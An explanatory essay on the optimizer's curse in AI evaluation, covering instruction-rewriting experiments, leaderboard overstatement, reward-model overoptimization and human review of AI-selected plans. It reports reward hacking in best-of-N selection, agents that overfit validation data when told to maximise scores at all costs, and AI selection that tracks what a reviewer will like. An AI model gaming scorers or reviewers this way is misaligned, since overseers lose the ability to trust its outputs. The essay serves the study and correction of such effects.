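A hospital that carries out one plan learns little about whether the plan's score was too high, because a single result includes a lot of luck. Developers of AI systems can often learn more. If a system answers questions with known answers, they can use one set of questions to choose among its outputs and then test the winner on hundreds of others. The winner's accuracy on the new questions serves as an estimate of its true value.

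Such tests can also show whether an overstatement came from random noise or from a stable flaw in the scorer. Random noise comes from chance, such as which questions the developer happened to pick, and averaging over fresh questions removes it. A stable flaw is an error the scorer repeats every time it rates a particular output, such as giving long answers too much credit.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

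Hu and Tang made the most detailed measurements, mainly using the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen2.5. Each run started with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In every round, the model received four of its mistakes and wrote four new versions of the instruction. A program scored these on a small selection set of questions and kept the best if it beat the current instruction. After 20 rounds, Hu and Tang compared the final instruction's score on the selection set with its accuracy on 600 held-out questions.

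The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types, sorting messages from bank customers into 77 types, and solving school mathematics problems. Hu and Tang fixed the design and hypotheses in writing before the main runs. Each run used the same selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions in every round. The examples of mistakes came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table gives averages over eight runs, in percentage points.

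| Model and task | Overstatement, 16 questions | Overstatement, 256 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, question types | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, question types | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, bank messages | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, mathematics | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. In the 16-question runs on bank messages, the logged score rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell slightly.

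On a set of 16 questions, one lucky answer adds 6.25 points to the score. Using 16 times as many questions cuts the standard deviation of the errors to a quarter. The formula for normal errors, (e²/t) κ_N, implies that the overstatement should then fall by a factor of between 4 (if error dominates the scores) and 16 (if real differences dominate). In the table it falls by a factor of 4 to 13. However, the formula describes a single choice, and each run made up to 20 choices.

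The scorer compared each response with a known correct answer, so the error was random noise from the choice of questions rather than a stable flaw in the scorer. Scoring again removes this noise only if the questions change, because a model given the same instruction and the same 16 questions will answer almost identically and benefit from the same luck.

The overstatement persisted with newer models and better starting points. Hu and Tang started Qwen3.5-4B from a competent instruction that it had written in an earlier run. With selection on 16 questions, the logged gains averaged 14.8 points on question types and 11.7 on bank messages, while the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. They also tested GEPA, a published program that improves instructions by having a language model reflect on failures. When GEPA started from its own best earlier result and selected on 16 questions, the gain measured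 by its scores was 25 points on each task, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

### Predicted and observed overstatement

Hu and Tang also checked whether the theory predicts the size of the overstatement. They took a prior from pilot runs, estimated the noise from individual answers, and calculated the expected overstatement for each new version that a run accepted. In the first round, when no earlier choice had used the questions, the average predicted overstatement with 16 questions was 9.0 points and the observed value was 9.1. With 64 questions, the prediction was 3.8 and the observed value 3.2. With 256, the prediction was 1.3 and the observed value 0.1.

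The prediction has to account for the acceptance step. With 16 questions, picking the best of four versions alone would produce an overstatement of 6.0 points, and requiring the winner to beat the current version adds another 3. This added overstatement is the satisficer's curse that Marks described. For example, a rewrite that truly lowers accuracy by one standard deviation of the scoring error will still beat the current version about 16% of the time, and when it does, its error averages 1.53 standard deviations.

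The close match at 16 questions is based on only 21 accepted versions, and some of the individual predictions were much less accurate. For bank messages, the prediction was 7.0 points and the observed value was 12.9. For the smaller model on question types, the prediction was 5.9 points and the observed value was 1.9.

For versions that replaced an already selected one, the predictions were too high. With 16 questions, the predicted value was 9.7 points and the observed value was 5.2. Hu and Tang suggest that "lock-in" is the cause. Suppose the current version is truly right half the time but got 10 of the 16 questions right by luck. A new version that is right 60% of the time has to get 11 right to replace it, and usually won't unless it benefits from the same lucky selection of questions. The current version's luck therefore raises the score that any rewrite, good or bad, needs to replace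 it.

Hu and Tang ran an exploratory comparison between three runs that drew new questions every round and three that kept the same questions. The runs with new questions accepted twice as many versions, but their real gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 for the runs that kept the same questions. Three runs per group are too few to settle the matter, but the result is consistent with lock-in, since most rewrites after the first round were harmful.

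### Why better estimates did not lead to better choices

Shrinkage worked well for estimating a winner's lead over the average of the versions in its round. With 16 questions, the winner's real lead was 1% to 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. Hu and Tang estimated the shrinkage factor by empirical Bayes, using only each run's own logs. This correction brought the winners' average lead to within 0.6 points of its held-out value, compared with an error of 5.0 points without it. The check used subsets of the questions from runs that had selected on 256 questions, so it mostly leaves out the effects of reusing a very small set.

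The correction was less useful for the total gain over a run. In 151 runs with 16 questions, the logged total gain was too high by 10.8 points on average, and shrinking the gain at each accepted step reduced this to 0.7. But the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical error in one run, fell only from 15.5 points to 10.7. Shrinkage cannot remove the chance error in the current version's score, which all four new versions share. Scoring only the first and current versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average error and reduced the root-mean-square error to 5.7 points. This used about a tenth of the run's scoring budget.

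Hu and Tang then based the decisions on the corrected values. Their Bayesian rule accepted the best new version only if its corrected gain was above zero, which can require a large measured gain. For example, if rewrites lower accuracy by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the measurement errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10, the measured gain has to exceed 20 points.

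Over whole runs with 16 questions, the rule did no better than keeping any version that scored higher. Across 32 pairs of runs, its final real accuracy averaged 2.1 points lower, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points lower to 0.1 points higher. Choosing a version on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half didn't help either.

The Bayesian rule did help when Hu and Tang tested single decisions, each with fresh questions. Simple acceptance lowered real accuracy by 0.47 points per decision, and the Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better by accepting a new version in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. The versions it accepted were no less likely to lower accuracy (59%, compared with 58% under simple acceptance).

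Shrinkage does not reorder equally noisy scores, so the rule can reject a round's top-scoring version but cannot identify a better one. A judge who knew the true values would have gained 1.40 points per decision, about five times as much as the rule.

Rejecting versions also limits progress over a whole run, because later rounds cannot build on a rejected improvement. On the question-type task, the first rewrite of the one-sentence instruction was usually a real improvement. A strict significance test seldom accepted any rewrite based on 16 questions, and it ended 7 to 12 points behind simple acceptance. Lock-in may also have made simple acceptance strict enough already.

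On question types, increasing the number of questions from 16 to 256 improved the choices, raising the real gain by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. Shrinkage makes the best use of 16 answers, but it adds no new information. On bank messages and mathematics, the larger set did not clearly improve the real gain, probably because so few rewrites were worth accepting.

### Leaderboards

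Picking the top model on a public leaderboard also means choosing the highest score, in this case among finished models. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much the leaders' scores are overstated on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on it, and recorded how far the winner's score in the sample exceeded its score on all the tasks. They then averaged these differences and scaled the average to the full number of tasks. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, each sample has 268, and the scaling factor is √(268/500), or 0.73. The samples have to be smaller than the benchmark because ordinary full-size resampling is unreliable when models are nearly tied.

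A February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, had 173 entries, with two tied for the lead at 79.2%. The leaders' score was overstated by an estimated 0.9 points. If all 173 entries had been equally good and their errors independent, the overstatement would have been about 4.9 points. The estimate is much smaller because many entries were clearly worse than the leaders, and because all entries faced the same tasks, so their errors were partly shared.

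Even 0.9 points matters when the top scores are close. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a leading group that cannot be ranked from the data.

Across the 14 benchmarks, the corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a benchmark of 50 tasks. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The average error in the top-ranked model's score was 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. Halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks.

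This error is random noise from the choice of tasks. The correction does not cover stable errors, such as the advantage a model gets from having seen the tasks in training.

Developers can also select among their own models before a leaderboard ranks them. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by people's votes between pairs of answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points on the Arena's scale. Some of that increase may be real improvement if the versions differ. But submitting several versions can raise the best score even when the underlying models are identical, and that gain comes entirely from voting noise. Scoring the published version on fresh votes would remove the gain from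 noise.

### Tuned prompts

Developers also tune a model's prompt before they report its score. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions, using two search methods and four budgets. They then scored a shortlist of prompts for each model on new questions. The highest score on those questions was, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 points above the researchers' reference value, depending on the subject and search method.

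Much of that gap comes from how the reference value is defined, not from the optimizer's curse. The reference value is based on a rule that picks a prompt at random from the shortlist, with slightly better odds for higher scorers. In the main experiments, a prompt with 40% accuracy gets only about 11% more weight than one with 30%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, so the best prompt's real lead over that average counts as error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps partly reflect differences between reporting rules.

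They also report results for a rule that picks the best prompt on half the questions and scores it on the other half, averaged over ten splits. The highest score on all the questions exceeds this held-out score by only 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four combinations of subject and search method. This gap is a better measure of the luck involved. If anything, it is slightly too large, because choosing on half the questions yields slightly worse prompts. The error is again random noise from the choice of questions.

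Zhang and colleagues found that reporting the highest score can change the conclusion about whether tuning helped. One model, Yi-1.5, answered 19.6% of the mathematics questions correctly with the default prompt. At one budget, the highest score after tuning was 21.4%, the held-out figure was 21.1%, and the reference value was 19.3%. The conclusion here depends less on luck than on whether the developer will use the best prompt or draw one almost at random.

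### Research agents with large validation sets

With thousands of validation examples, even a long search may cause little overstatement. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on the AI model Claude do machine learning research on eight datasets. An agent trained one model after another and checked each on a validation set, which for most tasks had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples. A second agent, which had no access to the validation set, then received a description of the winning method that was at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) long. It trained a new model from this description and largely matched the first agent's results.

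A short description has little room for luck with particular examples. Suppose a choice can depend on n validation examples only through one of M possible messages, fixed in advance. Then, with probability 1 − δ, no message leads to a model whose measured accuracy is off by more than

√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n)).

For 1,000 possible messages and a δ of 5%, the limit is 3.3 points with 5,000 examples but 58 points with 16 examples, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

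Bertran and colleagues also made the agents overfit by giving them access to the validation data and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than on held-out data. Short descriptions did not reproduce these gains. The agents had fitted their models to particular examples, so scoring the models again on those examples would not reveal the error, but scoring them on new ones would.

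In earlier work on agents that enter machine learning competitions, choosing an agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. This gain overstates what better selection could achieve, because choosing by test score also favours entries that were lucky on the test.

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause of the earlier decline with a system that scores every entry outside the agent, on the same hidden data. The system uses one part of the data to guide the search and another to choose the final entry. The average percentile rank kept improving during longer searches, from 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72. The researchers conclude that the decline came from noisy evaluation, not from agents memorising the data.

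Repeated scoring would not remove some of what they call noise. Earlier agents often split the data at random for each entry, and averaging over many splits removes the luck of the split. But some entries had bugs that raised their scores, and rerunning the same faulty code raises the score again.

### Reward models and the decline in true quality

A reward model scores answers without an answer key, and its errors come from the model itself. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of how best-of-N selection performs with such a scorer. Human ratings were too expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true values. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large model's preferences between pairs of answers. A language model then wrote up to 60,000 answers to a prompt, a small reward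 model picked the one it scored highest, and the large model scored that answer.

As the number of answers grew, the small model's score for the winner kept rising, but the true value rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that the true gain over a single answer follows

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N).

α and β depend on the reward model. The quantity d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's ordinary ones, and it grows slowly. It is 1.2 for 10 answers, 1.9 for 100, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. The gain is greatest where d equals α/(2β). If this happens at 100 answers, the formula implies that 44% of the gain is gone by 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers before they ran the larger test, which confirmed it.

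Independent normal noise could not have caused the fall, because it slows the rise in true value but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues think the main cause was extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers far beyond the point where extra length helps.

This flaw is stable, but larger reward models and more training data reduced it. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

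Gao and colleagues also replaced the language model, which had 1.2 billion parameters, with one that had 6 billion. The larger model wrote better answers, but the gap between the small reward model's scores and the true values was almost the same. They warn that neither model was capable enough to manipulate a scorer deliberately. Because a reward model supplied the true values, the results do not include errors that human judges make.

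*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rise and fall in true reward as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-N. Independent normal errors are an exception, and in the tests by Yano and colleagues, overall accuracy was still rising after thousands of answers. The 2025 paper proposes hedging, which means finding how strongly to select before the true reward starts to fall.

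### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Another approach is to give less credit to answers that the reward model is unlikely to judge well. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, developed a version that needs no extra human ratings. They took a language model's ordinary answers to mathematics questions and trained a second network to predict how the reward model represents each answer internally. The network predicts well for familiar kinds of answer and poorly for unusual ones, so a large prediction error is a sign that the reward model may be out of its depth. The adjusted score is

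reward − λ × prediction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues tested it on a language model with 3 billion parameters and up to 512 answers per question. Each cell of the table gives the highest accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy with 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
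| Harder mathematics | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On school mathematics, the penalty removed most of the decline and also raised the peak. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th to first. The long answer also ignored the required format, so part of the improvement may come from screening out badly formatted answers.

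On the two harder tests, Yu and colleagues got the best results by ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer. For mixed reasoning with 512 answers, this gave 22.1% accuracy, twice the accuracy of combining the reward with the penalty. The reward model's scores made selection worse there, and the penalty only partly made up for it.

Like shrinkage, the penalty lowers scores more when they are likely to be unreliable. But it measures how unusual an answer is, which is only a rough guide to the size of the error in its score. In the hospital, the penalty would lower the score of an excellent plan that resembled none of the others. It would also do little to correct for a flaw that most of the plans share, such as underestimating how many nurses a change requires, because the network would have learned to treat such plans as normal.

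## Whether the corrections carry over to human review of AI plans

In most of the tests just described, researchers could check a selected output against an answer key or a larger set of questions. When the output is a plan to shorten hospital waits, the only check is the director's opinion of it. That opinion is a fresh score, and fresh scores are right on average only if their errors are unrelated to the errors that helped pick the plan. An AI system that learned from what people write and approve of will probably make some of the same mistakes as the people who review its plans.

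### An error that the AI and the reviewer share

The calculation below is a model with invented figures and normal distributions throughout. Measure everything from the average plan, and write the AI's score A and the director's score R for the same plan as

A = μ + S + X, and R = μ + S + Y.

μ is the plan's true value and S is an error that the AI and the director both make about that plan. X is the AI's own error and Y the director's own. All four are independent, with variances s², c², a² and r² in that order. The AI's scores then have standard deviation t = √(s² + c² + a²).

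The AI scores N plans and passes on the one with the highest A, whose score averages t κ_N. By the argument that earlier split a winner's lead into true gain and error, each part of A accounts for a share of that lead equal to its share of the variance. The winner's shared error therefore averages c²/t² times its lead, and its true value s²/t² times its lead. The director's own error averages zero because it played no part in the choice:

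average true gain = (s²/t) κ_N, and the director's average overstatement = (c²/t) κ_N.

The earlier example, in which a second analyst shared half of the hospital's error variance, is one case of this. In that example, c² is 8 and t is 5, which gives 4.0 minutes.

If the true values have a standard deviation of 1, and the shared error and the AI's own error each have a standard deviation of 0.5, then t is 1.22. With 100 plans, the winner's true value averages 2.05 above that of the average plan. The AI's score for the winner averages 3.07, which is 1.02 too high, and the director's averages 2.56, which is 0.51 too high. An unprompted reading by the director therefore removes half of the AI's overstatement.

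The overstatement depends on how much of the director's error the AI shares. If the AI is as accurate as before but shares none of that error, the director's score is right on average. At the other extreme, the AI selects plans by predicting the director's score, and its predictions are perfect. It then shares all of the director's error, and if that error also has a standard deviation of 0.5, the overstatement doubles.

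| Plans drafted | Winner's true gain | Director's overstatement, no shared error | Shared error of 0.5 | AI predicts the director's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 2.05 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 2.65 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 1.32 |

The true gain is the same in all three cases, so the patients do equally well and only the director's forecast changes. The last column is an extreme, since no system could predict a reviewer's momentary slips, but a system could learn the reviewer's lasting preferences. Developers train reward models on people's choices to do something close to this.

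A more accurate AI scorer can make the director's forecast less accurate. If the AI's own error disappeared and the shared error stayed, the true gain would rise to 2.24, but the director's overstatement would also rise, to 0.56. The AI's scores would then depend only on true value and the shared error, so it would select more strongly for both.

An error shared by all the plans, such as a bad forecast of patient numbers next winter, does not grow with N, but all of it remains in the director's score.

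In this model, shrinkage can still prevent overoptimism about a plan that an AI selected. If the director's own error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the shrinkage factor for a plan drawn at random is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 0.67. Multiplying the winner's average review score of 2.56 by this factor gives 1.71, which is below the true value of 2.05. When the AI predicts the director's score perfectly, the average review score is 3.07, and the same factor gives 2.05, which matches the true value. A director who has the right prior and counts the shared error among their own errors is never too optimistic about the winner on average, even if they don't account for the selection.

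That is somewhat reassuring, but it requires the director to know s and c for plans written by this AI system, and both are hard to find out.

### A prior for plans of a new kind

The hospital based its prior on projects that people had devised and other hospitals had carried out. If the AI system's plans are worth 7 minutes on average instead of 10, every corrected value is 1.9 minutes too high. A director who could see all 100 scores might notice that the batch was poor, but one who receives only the winner has no other scores to judge the batch by.

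Research proposals show that the gap between human and AI work can be real. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI agents read the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025 and wrote proposals, more than 90,000 in all, for comparison with the papers that people in the same area published in 2026. When experts reviewed a number of them without knowing their origin, the AI proposals lagged behind the human papers least in presentation and most in expected success. Proposals whose ideas matched no human paper did worst. A prior that someone had fitted to published papers would therefore be too generous to AI proposals in general, and most generous to the ones that look original. (These are experts' expectations of success, not results.)

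A prior may need updating even when the system and task stay the same. When Hu and Tang had models rewrite instructions for sorting questions, at least 75% of the first rewrites improved accuracy, but in later rounds, across all their tasks, at most 39% did. A prior estimated from the first round would have been badly wrong by the second.

### What repeat reviews can measure

A director can estimate r, the standard deviation of their own error, by reading the same plans twice, some weeks apart, or by asking a colleague to read them too, and then comparing the readings. This comparison can't help estimate c if both readings contain the shared error.

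This can make matters worse. Suppose the director measures r as 0.5, assumes that is the whole error, and multiplies scores by 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. The winner's average review score of 2.56 becomes 2.05, which happens to be right because the effects of ignoring shared error and ignoring selection cancel. Now suppose the director averages four independent readings. The measured error is half as large, so the discount is smaller and the corrected value is 2.41, which is 0.36 too high. As the number of readings grows, the discount approaches zero and the overestimate approaches 0.51. The extra readings make the director more confident but provide no better evidence about the shared error.

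Agreement between the AI and the director doesn't settle the question either. In the worked example, their scores have a correlation of 0.83 across ordinary plans. The correlation would be the same if the standard deviations were reversed, to 0.5 for the true values and 1 for the shared error. But the winner of 100 plans would then have a true gain of only 0.51, and the director would overrate it by 2.05. Telling the two cases apart requires outcomes or an evaluator who makes different mistakes, because the AI's and the director's scores would look the same in both, however many plans they scored.

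### How reliable expert reviewers are

The TASTE study (Baig et al., August 2026) is one of the few to measure how consistently human experts judge AI-written safety proposals. The experts agreed an estimated 77% of the time on 92 pairs where the better proposal was fairly clear, but much less often on unfiltered proposals.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety took part. Four of them read each set of three proposals, which answered the same question. When they worked alone, two researchers ranked two proposals in the same order 53% of the time across judgments of all confidence levels, barely better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each revised judgment with those of the two researchers who had not been in that conversation. After these discussions, agreement across all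 judgments was 49%. Agreement improved only for judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%.

An agreement rate can be turned into a rough shrinkage factor. If two reviewers' scores are normal and have correlation ρ, they put a random pair in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

An agreement rate of 53% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09, and 68% to about 0.54. The correlation is a ceiling on α, because errors the reviewers share raise it just as real differences in quality do. In the worked example, the correlation is 0.83, while the right α for a randomly drawn plan is 0.67. So a reviewer like these should keep at most about a tenth of a proposal's lead over the average proposal when scoring it alone and without much confidence, and at most about half when confident and after talking it over.

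Those factors apply to this material and this amount of effort. The AI system had already discarded the weaker drafts, and three good proposals are harder to tell apart than three random ones. A reader of Baig and colleagues' post also calculated that the researchers spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that anyone could form a considered opinion in that time.

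In the recorded conversations, one researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of disagreements, both found it confusing in 6%, and one did not know about relevant earlier work in 9%. A second reader can catch these problems. In another 23%, the researchers expected different results, such as how widely a technique would work. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and it is not clear that anyone was wrong. A mistake that all ten researchers make produces no disagreement, so these figures cannot include it. Such shared mistakes are more likely because the researchers came from just two organisations.

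The 77% agreement figure compares one researcher's preference with other researchers' scores, and often a different person scored each proposal. Agreement was 83% for the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 recorded preferences, so a model that does well on TASTE has largely learned to agree with one person.

### Whether an AI judge could do the reviewing

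If an AI model judged proposals as well as the researchers, the director could use it for a cheap second opinion, but the results so far are discouraging. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which agreed with the recorded preferences between about 41% and 60% of the time. On 92 pairs, the score of a model that guesses has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The best of 19 models guessing independently would score nearly 60% on average, so the optimizer's curse alone could explain the top score.

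These scores are probably not all luck. The leading model, Anthropic's Fable 5, improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score proposals one at a time. It reached 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. But that figure and the overall 60% imply that it agreed with the researchers on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Eighteen pairs is a tiny sample, but best-of-N requires exactly this kind of comparison. Models tend to give the question too much weight, and agreement on these pairs rose by 17 points when Baig and colleagues hid it.

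Strong general ability does not seem to be enough. Baig and colleagues report that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by roughly 10 points either way, so the models' ranking means little.

### The drafts a reviewer never sees

TASTE also shows how much selection can precede a human review. For each question, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals in 20 batches of four, and the same model, acting as grader, kept the best of each batch. An AI agent then cut the remaining 20 to three, aiming for variety and a high score on a quality measure. Finally, the system rewrote each of the three in ten versions, and a judge picked the best one. The researchers saw only the resulting three proposals. Their rubric contained lengthy grading instructions but no mention of the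 discarded drafts.

No single N describes this selection, because the 80 drafts were not 80 independent ideas and the last stage chose among wordings of the same idea. Quality was measured by a proposal's similarity to the closest of 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written, and the reviewers' rubric gave top marks to ideas at the level of such researchers. Baig and colleagues judged that selecting this way improved the proposals but made them less novel. It also moved the selection some way toward the last column of the table above, where the AI selects for what the reviewer will like.

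Only 14% of the 1,071 scores the reviewers gave before and after discussion were fours or fives. The average was 2.5, between "surprisingly good for LLM, but weak for a human" and the level of a junior researcher.

In the model, how much it matters that the reviewer doesn't know N depends on what else they know. Suppose the director knows the correct variances for the worked example and gives a plan a score of 2.0. If the AI wrote only that plan, its expected true value is 1.3. If it is the winner of 10 plans, its expected true value is about 1.5, rising to about 1.8 for 100 plans and about 2.1 for 1,000. A larger N makes the director's raw scores too high on average, but it also raises the right estimate for any given score, because beating 999 rivals is good evidence that a plan is valuable.

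All this assumes that the AI's selection has some skill of its own. If the AI instead picks by perfectly predicting the director's score, its choice adds nothing to the director's own judgment, and a plan with a review score of 2.0 is worth 1.3 whatever N is. If that plan is the winner of 100, it is worth 1.8 under the first selection rule and 1.3 under the second, and a director who knows N but not the rule can't tell which value is right.

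If the director can also see the AI's score for the winning plan, the number of plans, N, doesn't affect the best estimate, just as in ordinary shrinkage. In the worked example, the best estimate is 0.36 times the sum of the two scores, however many plans there are. A large N is still a reason for suspicion if some errors are extremely large, because a longer search has more chances of finding one.

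### Research ideas before and after someone carried them out

For most plans that reviewers approve, nobody compares the review with the result. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) makes this comparison for research ideas about how to prompt language models. In an earlier study by the same researchers, experts scored ideas from people and from an AI agent without knowing which were which, and gave the AI's ideas higher scores. In the new study, 43 researchers each received one of these ideas at random, 24 from the AI and 19 from people, and spent about 100 hours carrying it out and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

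| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell further than scores for the human ones on all four measures, by margins that chance would rarely produce. The AI ideas ended up scoring lower than the human ideas, but with 43 projects that final difference could easily be due to chance.

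The row for effectiveness matters most to the director. On average, the experts predicted the effectiveness of human ideas correctly but overrated the AI's by nearly two points. Reviewers who had checked their own record on human ideas would have had good reason to conclude that they needed no correction. They would then have assumed the same about the AI's ideas, where they did need one.

This may have been the optimizer's curse, since the AI's ideas had been selected from a large pool. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent produced 4,000 seed ideas for each topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament, which repeatedly pairs entries with similar records. The 49 people who supplied the human ideas had no such pool to choose from.

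But the experts' scores were not used in that tournament, and the ideas that were carried out were assigned at random, so random noise in the experts' scores should have averaged out for both groups. The selection could have caused the drop only if the ranking program and the experts shared errors, as in the model. Perhaps both overrated the same kinds of ideas.

Experts could also overrate AI ideas that nobody had selected, because an AI system might write every idea, good or bad, in a way that appeals to reviewers. Si and colleagues' data cannot separate this effect from selection, because no one carried out a random sample of the 4,000 seeds. If the scores of unselected AI ideas fell just as much once the ideas were carried out, the cause would be a bias in how people read AI writing, and asking about N would not help.

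Si and colleagues examined several other explanations, including the possibility that the people carrying out the ideas had changed them. They found about three changes to each idea in both groups, all to details of the experiments. Some of these changes did hurt the ideas. For six AI ideas, automatic scoring replaced the planned evaluation by human judges, which proved too expensive. One of the six had excited its first reviewers largely because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. Leaving out all six ideas did not change the conclusions.

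Effort might also have differed. The people assigned AI ideas worked 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for those assigned human ideas. But reviewers scored both groups the same on code quality and nearly the same on faithfulness to the original idea.

A change in standards explains part of the drop in scores. Experts who read a bare idea often assumed that the method would work, and one wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Experts who read a finished paper found missing comparisons, high costs and weak measurements in the results. This also lowered the overall score of human ideas, by 0.6 points, but did not change their effectiveness score. So the harsher standard does not account for the gap unless such weaknesses are harder to see in AI ideas until someone tries them out, which is itself a form of the problem.

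Si and colleagues report that scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and that the correlation was moderately negative for the excitement of AI ideas. If this holds more widely, the shrinkage factor should give almost no weight to an expert's enthusiasm for one AI idea over another. However, the sample is small, and noise in both sets of scores pulls any correlation toward zero. The AI agent also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, but *IdeaTaste* suggests that the pattern had not disappeared by 2026, since expected success was still where AI proposals lagged most.

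### Whether outcomes ever come back

Si and colleagues paid people $20 an hour plus a bonus of $600 for each completed project, and $50 for each of 181 reviews. At these rates, outcomes for 43 ideas cost more than $120,000 in pay alone, even though the ideas were deliberately kept small enough for one person to finish in three months. Few organisations would spend that much to find out how good their reviewers are.

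A hospital is in a better position than most because it already records its waiting times, but it carries out only one plan at a time. By the time it has completed the seven or so plans needed to detect a 4-minute overstatement, it may well be using a different AI system, whose errors the record does not describe.

Some plans won't produce outcomes in time to check the reviews against them. Baig and colleagues measured agreement with experts because much AI safety research concerns systems that do not exist yet, so nobody can test a proposal on them. Reviewers of such plans can measure only the noise in their own judgments. Even a good track record gives little protection against extreme cases, as Demski argued in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, and the plan that wins a long search tends to be an extreme case.

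### What a reviewer can do

The director can begin by asking how many drafts the system wrote, how many were substantially different plans, and how it chose among them. Enke's reminders about hidden numbers reduced neglect without any formula, and these questions may have a similar effect. How the system chose is more useful to know than how many drafts it wrote. If the score came from a simulation of patients moving through the department, its errors probably differ from the director's. If it came from a model trained on plans the director had approved, the director's approval is weak evidence, and someone else should review the plan.

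It also helps for reviewers to write down their own score before looking at the AI's. In the worked example, a director who sees the AI's score first and moves halfway toward it will overrate the winner by 0.77 instead of 0.51. The harm comes from letting the AI's score influence one that is supposed to be separate. Because the AI's score does contain information, the two can be combined afterwards, with weights fixed in advance.

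The director can also ask for a few of the rejected plans, picked at random and mixed in with the winner without labels. In the worked example, the winner should outscore the average of four such plans by about 2.6, with a standard deviation of about 1. If the winner usually does no better than the rejected plans, the AI's selection adds nothing the director can see, and the number of drafts doesn't matter. The director's scores for the rejected plans also give a rough prior mean for this system's work. The comparison doesn't expose an error that the AI and the director share, because that error would also raise the winner's score with the director.

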